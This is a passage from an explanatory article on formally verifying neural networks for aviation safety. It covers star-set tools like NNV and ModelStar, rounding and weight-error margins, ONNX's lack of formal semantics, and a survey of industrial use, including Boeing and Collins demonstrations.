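Star-set proofs ignore rounding, but the aircraft's computer rounds after nearly every operation. In the competition, Ladner and colleagues now rerun every counterexample with one fixed version of the program ONNX Runtime. They acknowledge that this makes borderline verdicts reproducible but still dependent on the software. An aircraft computer running a different program might give a different answer.

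The usual remedy is to prove slightly more than necessary. The size of the extra margin can come from a standard bound. If a neuron adds up 800 products in 32-bit arithmetic, the rounding error is at most about

800 × 2⁻²⁴ ≈ 0.00005

times the sum of the products' absolute values, in whatever order the computer adds them. If those absolute values add up to 1,000, the result is off by at most 0.05.

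Later layers can amplify the rounding error, so a margin for the whole network has to account for every layer. One way to do this would be to add a predicate variable to the star for each neuron, ranging over that neuron's possible rounding error. The output star would then contain both the exact and the rounded results, but it would need one more generator per neuron. The verifier's own calculations would need similar protection against rounding error.

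For a life estimate in hours, such errors are probably too small to matter, except in a monotonicity property with no tolerance.

The network file is another weakness. Roy and colleagues explain that ONNX, the standard format, has no formal semantics, meaning no mathematical definition of what each operation computes. Its informal description also changes from version to version. A verifier and the deployed program could therefore interpret the same file differently, and nobody could prove which is right.

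A working group formed in 2024 to define a subset of ONNX for safety-related uses, but it had announced no release date by 2026. For now, VNN-LIB 2.0 states what any network format must define, so that a precise version of ONNX can be adopted later. Until then, an engineer should at least record which version of ONNX a proof assumes. Roy and colleagues say people sometimes omit this.

### Errors in the weights

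Rounding or hardware faults may also make the weights on the aircraft differ from the ones the engineer verified. ModelStar, part of NNV3, represents such errors as a star.

Take a neuron with weights 2 and −1, no bias, and fixed inputs 3 and 1. Its output before the activation function is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. If the weights change by α₁ and α₂, the output becomes

5 + 3α₁ + α₂.

This is an affine function of the two errors, so a star represents it exactly. If each error is at most 0.1 in either direction, the output lies between 4.6 and 5.4. One predicate variable with that range can replace the original two without loss, because no other neuron uses these weights. A fully connected layer with 65,536 weights and 256 neurons therefore needs only 256 generators.

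A convolution is harder because it applies the same weights at every position. An error in one weight changes many outputs together, and replacing the weight errors with one variable per output ignores this link. Zubair and colleagues still make this replacement in layers with far more weights than neurons. On a digit classifier, two early layers that did not need the replacement tolerated errors of 0.5% and 0.2% of their weight range on every test image, while the three layers that needed it tolerated at most 0.05%.

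They also tested one of the Collins networks. They chose three monotonicity and three robustness properties that hold with the original weights, fixed the input at the middle of each permitted range, and varied all the weights in one layer at a time. The weight errors started at 0.01% of the layer's weight range and went up to 1% in some convolutional layers and 5% in the last layer. As expected, the proofs failed once the errors were large enough. Because the input was fixed, the results do not cover a noisy sensor combined with inexact weights. Allowing both would mean multiplying uncertain quantities, and a star can only approximate the result.

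ModelStar verified 69 of 100 images, against 13 for Certificated-Robust, in a test with errors in only one of the network's six layers. Those errors were as large as the ones from eight-bit rounding, which allows 256 levels and so moves a weight by at most half a step, or 1/510 of the weights' range. When Zubair and colleagues varied the third and fourth layers together, they tested errors of at most 0.03%, less than a sixth of the eight-bit rounding error.

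The comparison with Certificated-Robust also has a weakness. The original code was unavailable, so Zubair and colleagues wrote their own version from the published algorithm. It was faster than ModelStar on the later layers of the digit classifier but proved fewer images robust.

Quantised networks often calculate in fixed-point arithmetic, which uses whole numbers with an implied scale. Tumlin and colleagues say ModelStar does not yet model this arithmetic, and they plan to add it. For now, ModelStar can show that a network tolerates some inaccuracy in its weights, but it cannot verify the complete program that runs on a small chip.

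### MATLAB and the commercial alternative

NNV needs a MATLAB licence. Many engineering companies already have one, and they may find a MATLAB tool easier to adopt than several Python packages. A company that trains its networks in Python has to export them and maintain a second environment. Tumlin and colleagues say they made their Python version partly to widen adoption.

On the maintenance benchmark, this dependence is already avoidable. According to Ladner and colleagues, n2v and nnenum need no external licence, and both solved all 62 instances. But n2v is much weaker than NNV at proving properties outside this benchmark, so the choice of language affects what a company can verify.

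MathWorks' own library is a serious alternative for MATLAB users because it matched NNV on the Collins networks and has an interface to α,β-CROWN. However, Tumlin and colleagues say it does not cover graphs, video or uncertain weights.

### Evidence from practice

In the most complete recent survey, Newcomb and Ochoa found little use of formal methods for safety-critical machine learning outside research. They searched four digital libraries and selected 46 studies from 916 results. The studies date from 2020 to mid-2025 and include the one by Kirov and colleagues. Most used small or medium-sized networks, and many relied on narrow benchmarks that nobody had validated in real conditions. The methods also require considerable expertise, and few studies discuss how to fit them into common machine-learning software or deployment.

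Nearly all the studies verify a network only after training. This is inconvenient because an engineer who finds violations at that stage, such as the 47 in the Collins results, has to train the network again. Newcomb and Ochoa recommend building the checks into training, so that violations can guide the corrections.

The review probably underestimates industrial activity because it excludes company reports and anything else without peer review, including the EASA and Collins report. Companies may also have little reason to publish how they verify their products. But only seven of the 46 studies fully discussed their limitations, which suggests that the published record may be too favourable.

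The clearest industrial examples are demonstrations. Cofer reports that engineers used Marabou, a solver-based verifier, on a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. They proved that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder that is less than 2,750 metres away and flying in the same direction. They also found that the aircraft fails to turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, an unwanted behaviour that the developers could then correct.

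Collins has also worked on a design that depends less on verifying the network. A monitor predicts where the network's flight plan will lead, and a conventional backup planner takes over if the plan looks unsafe. Newcomb and Ochoa describe how the developers applied formal methods to the monitor and the decision logic, which are ordinary software. The design can protect against faults in networks too large to verify, if a safe backup exists and the monitor reacts in time.

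The evidence is weaker outside aviation. CERN reviewed verification methods for its control systems in 2025, and Continental discussed the effects of rounding in 2026. NNV's developers have tested it on lung X-rays and models of electricity grids, using public datasets and standard test systems. These examples show that engineers are interested and that the tools can process the data, but not that a hospital, grid operator or carmaker relies on a star-set proof.

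Supporters of partial proofs argue that certification never depends on one kind of evidence. Cofer lists NNV alongside run-time monitors, checks for unfamiliar inputs and several forms of testing, and says progress is possible now on simple or low-criticality functions. The maintenance network supports this view, because an analysis that takes less than a second can find bad behaviour or rule it out around a recorded history, and engineers can repeat it after every round of training.

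Each proof leaves out something the aircraft depends on: histories outside the test data, rounding, the meaning of the network file, or the arithmetic of the final chip. Urban and Miné's account of conventional avionics shows that such gaps can be closed, but doing so took a set of specialised tools. For a small network with numerical inputs, the remaining work looks like demanding but familiar engineering. For a camera network with 1.2 million inputs, star-set tools cannot yet provide the proof about the ideal network that all the other steps would depend on.
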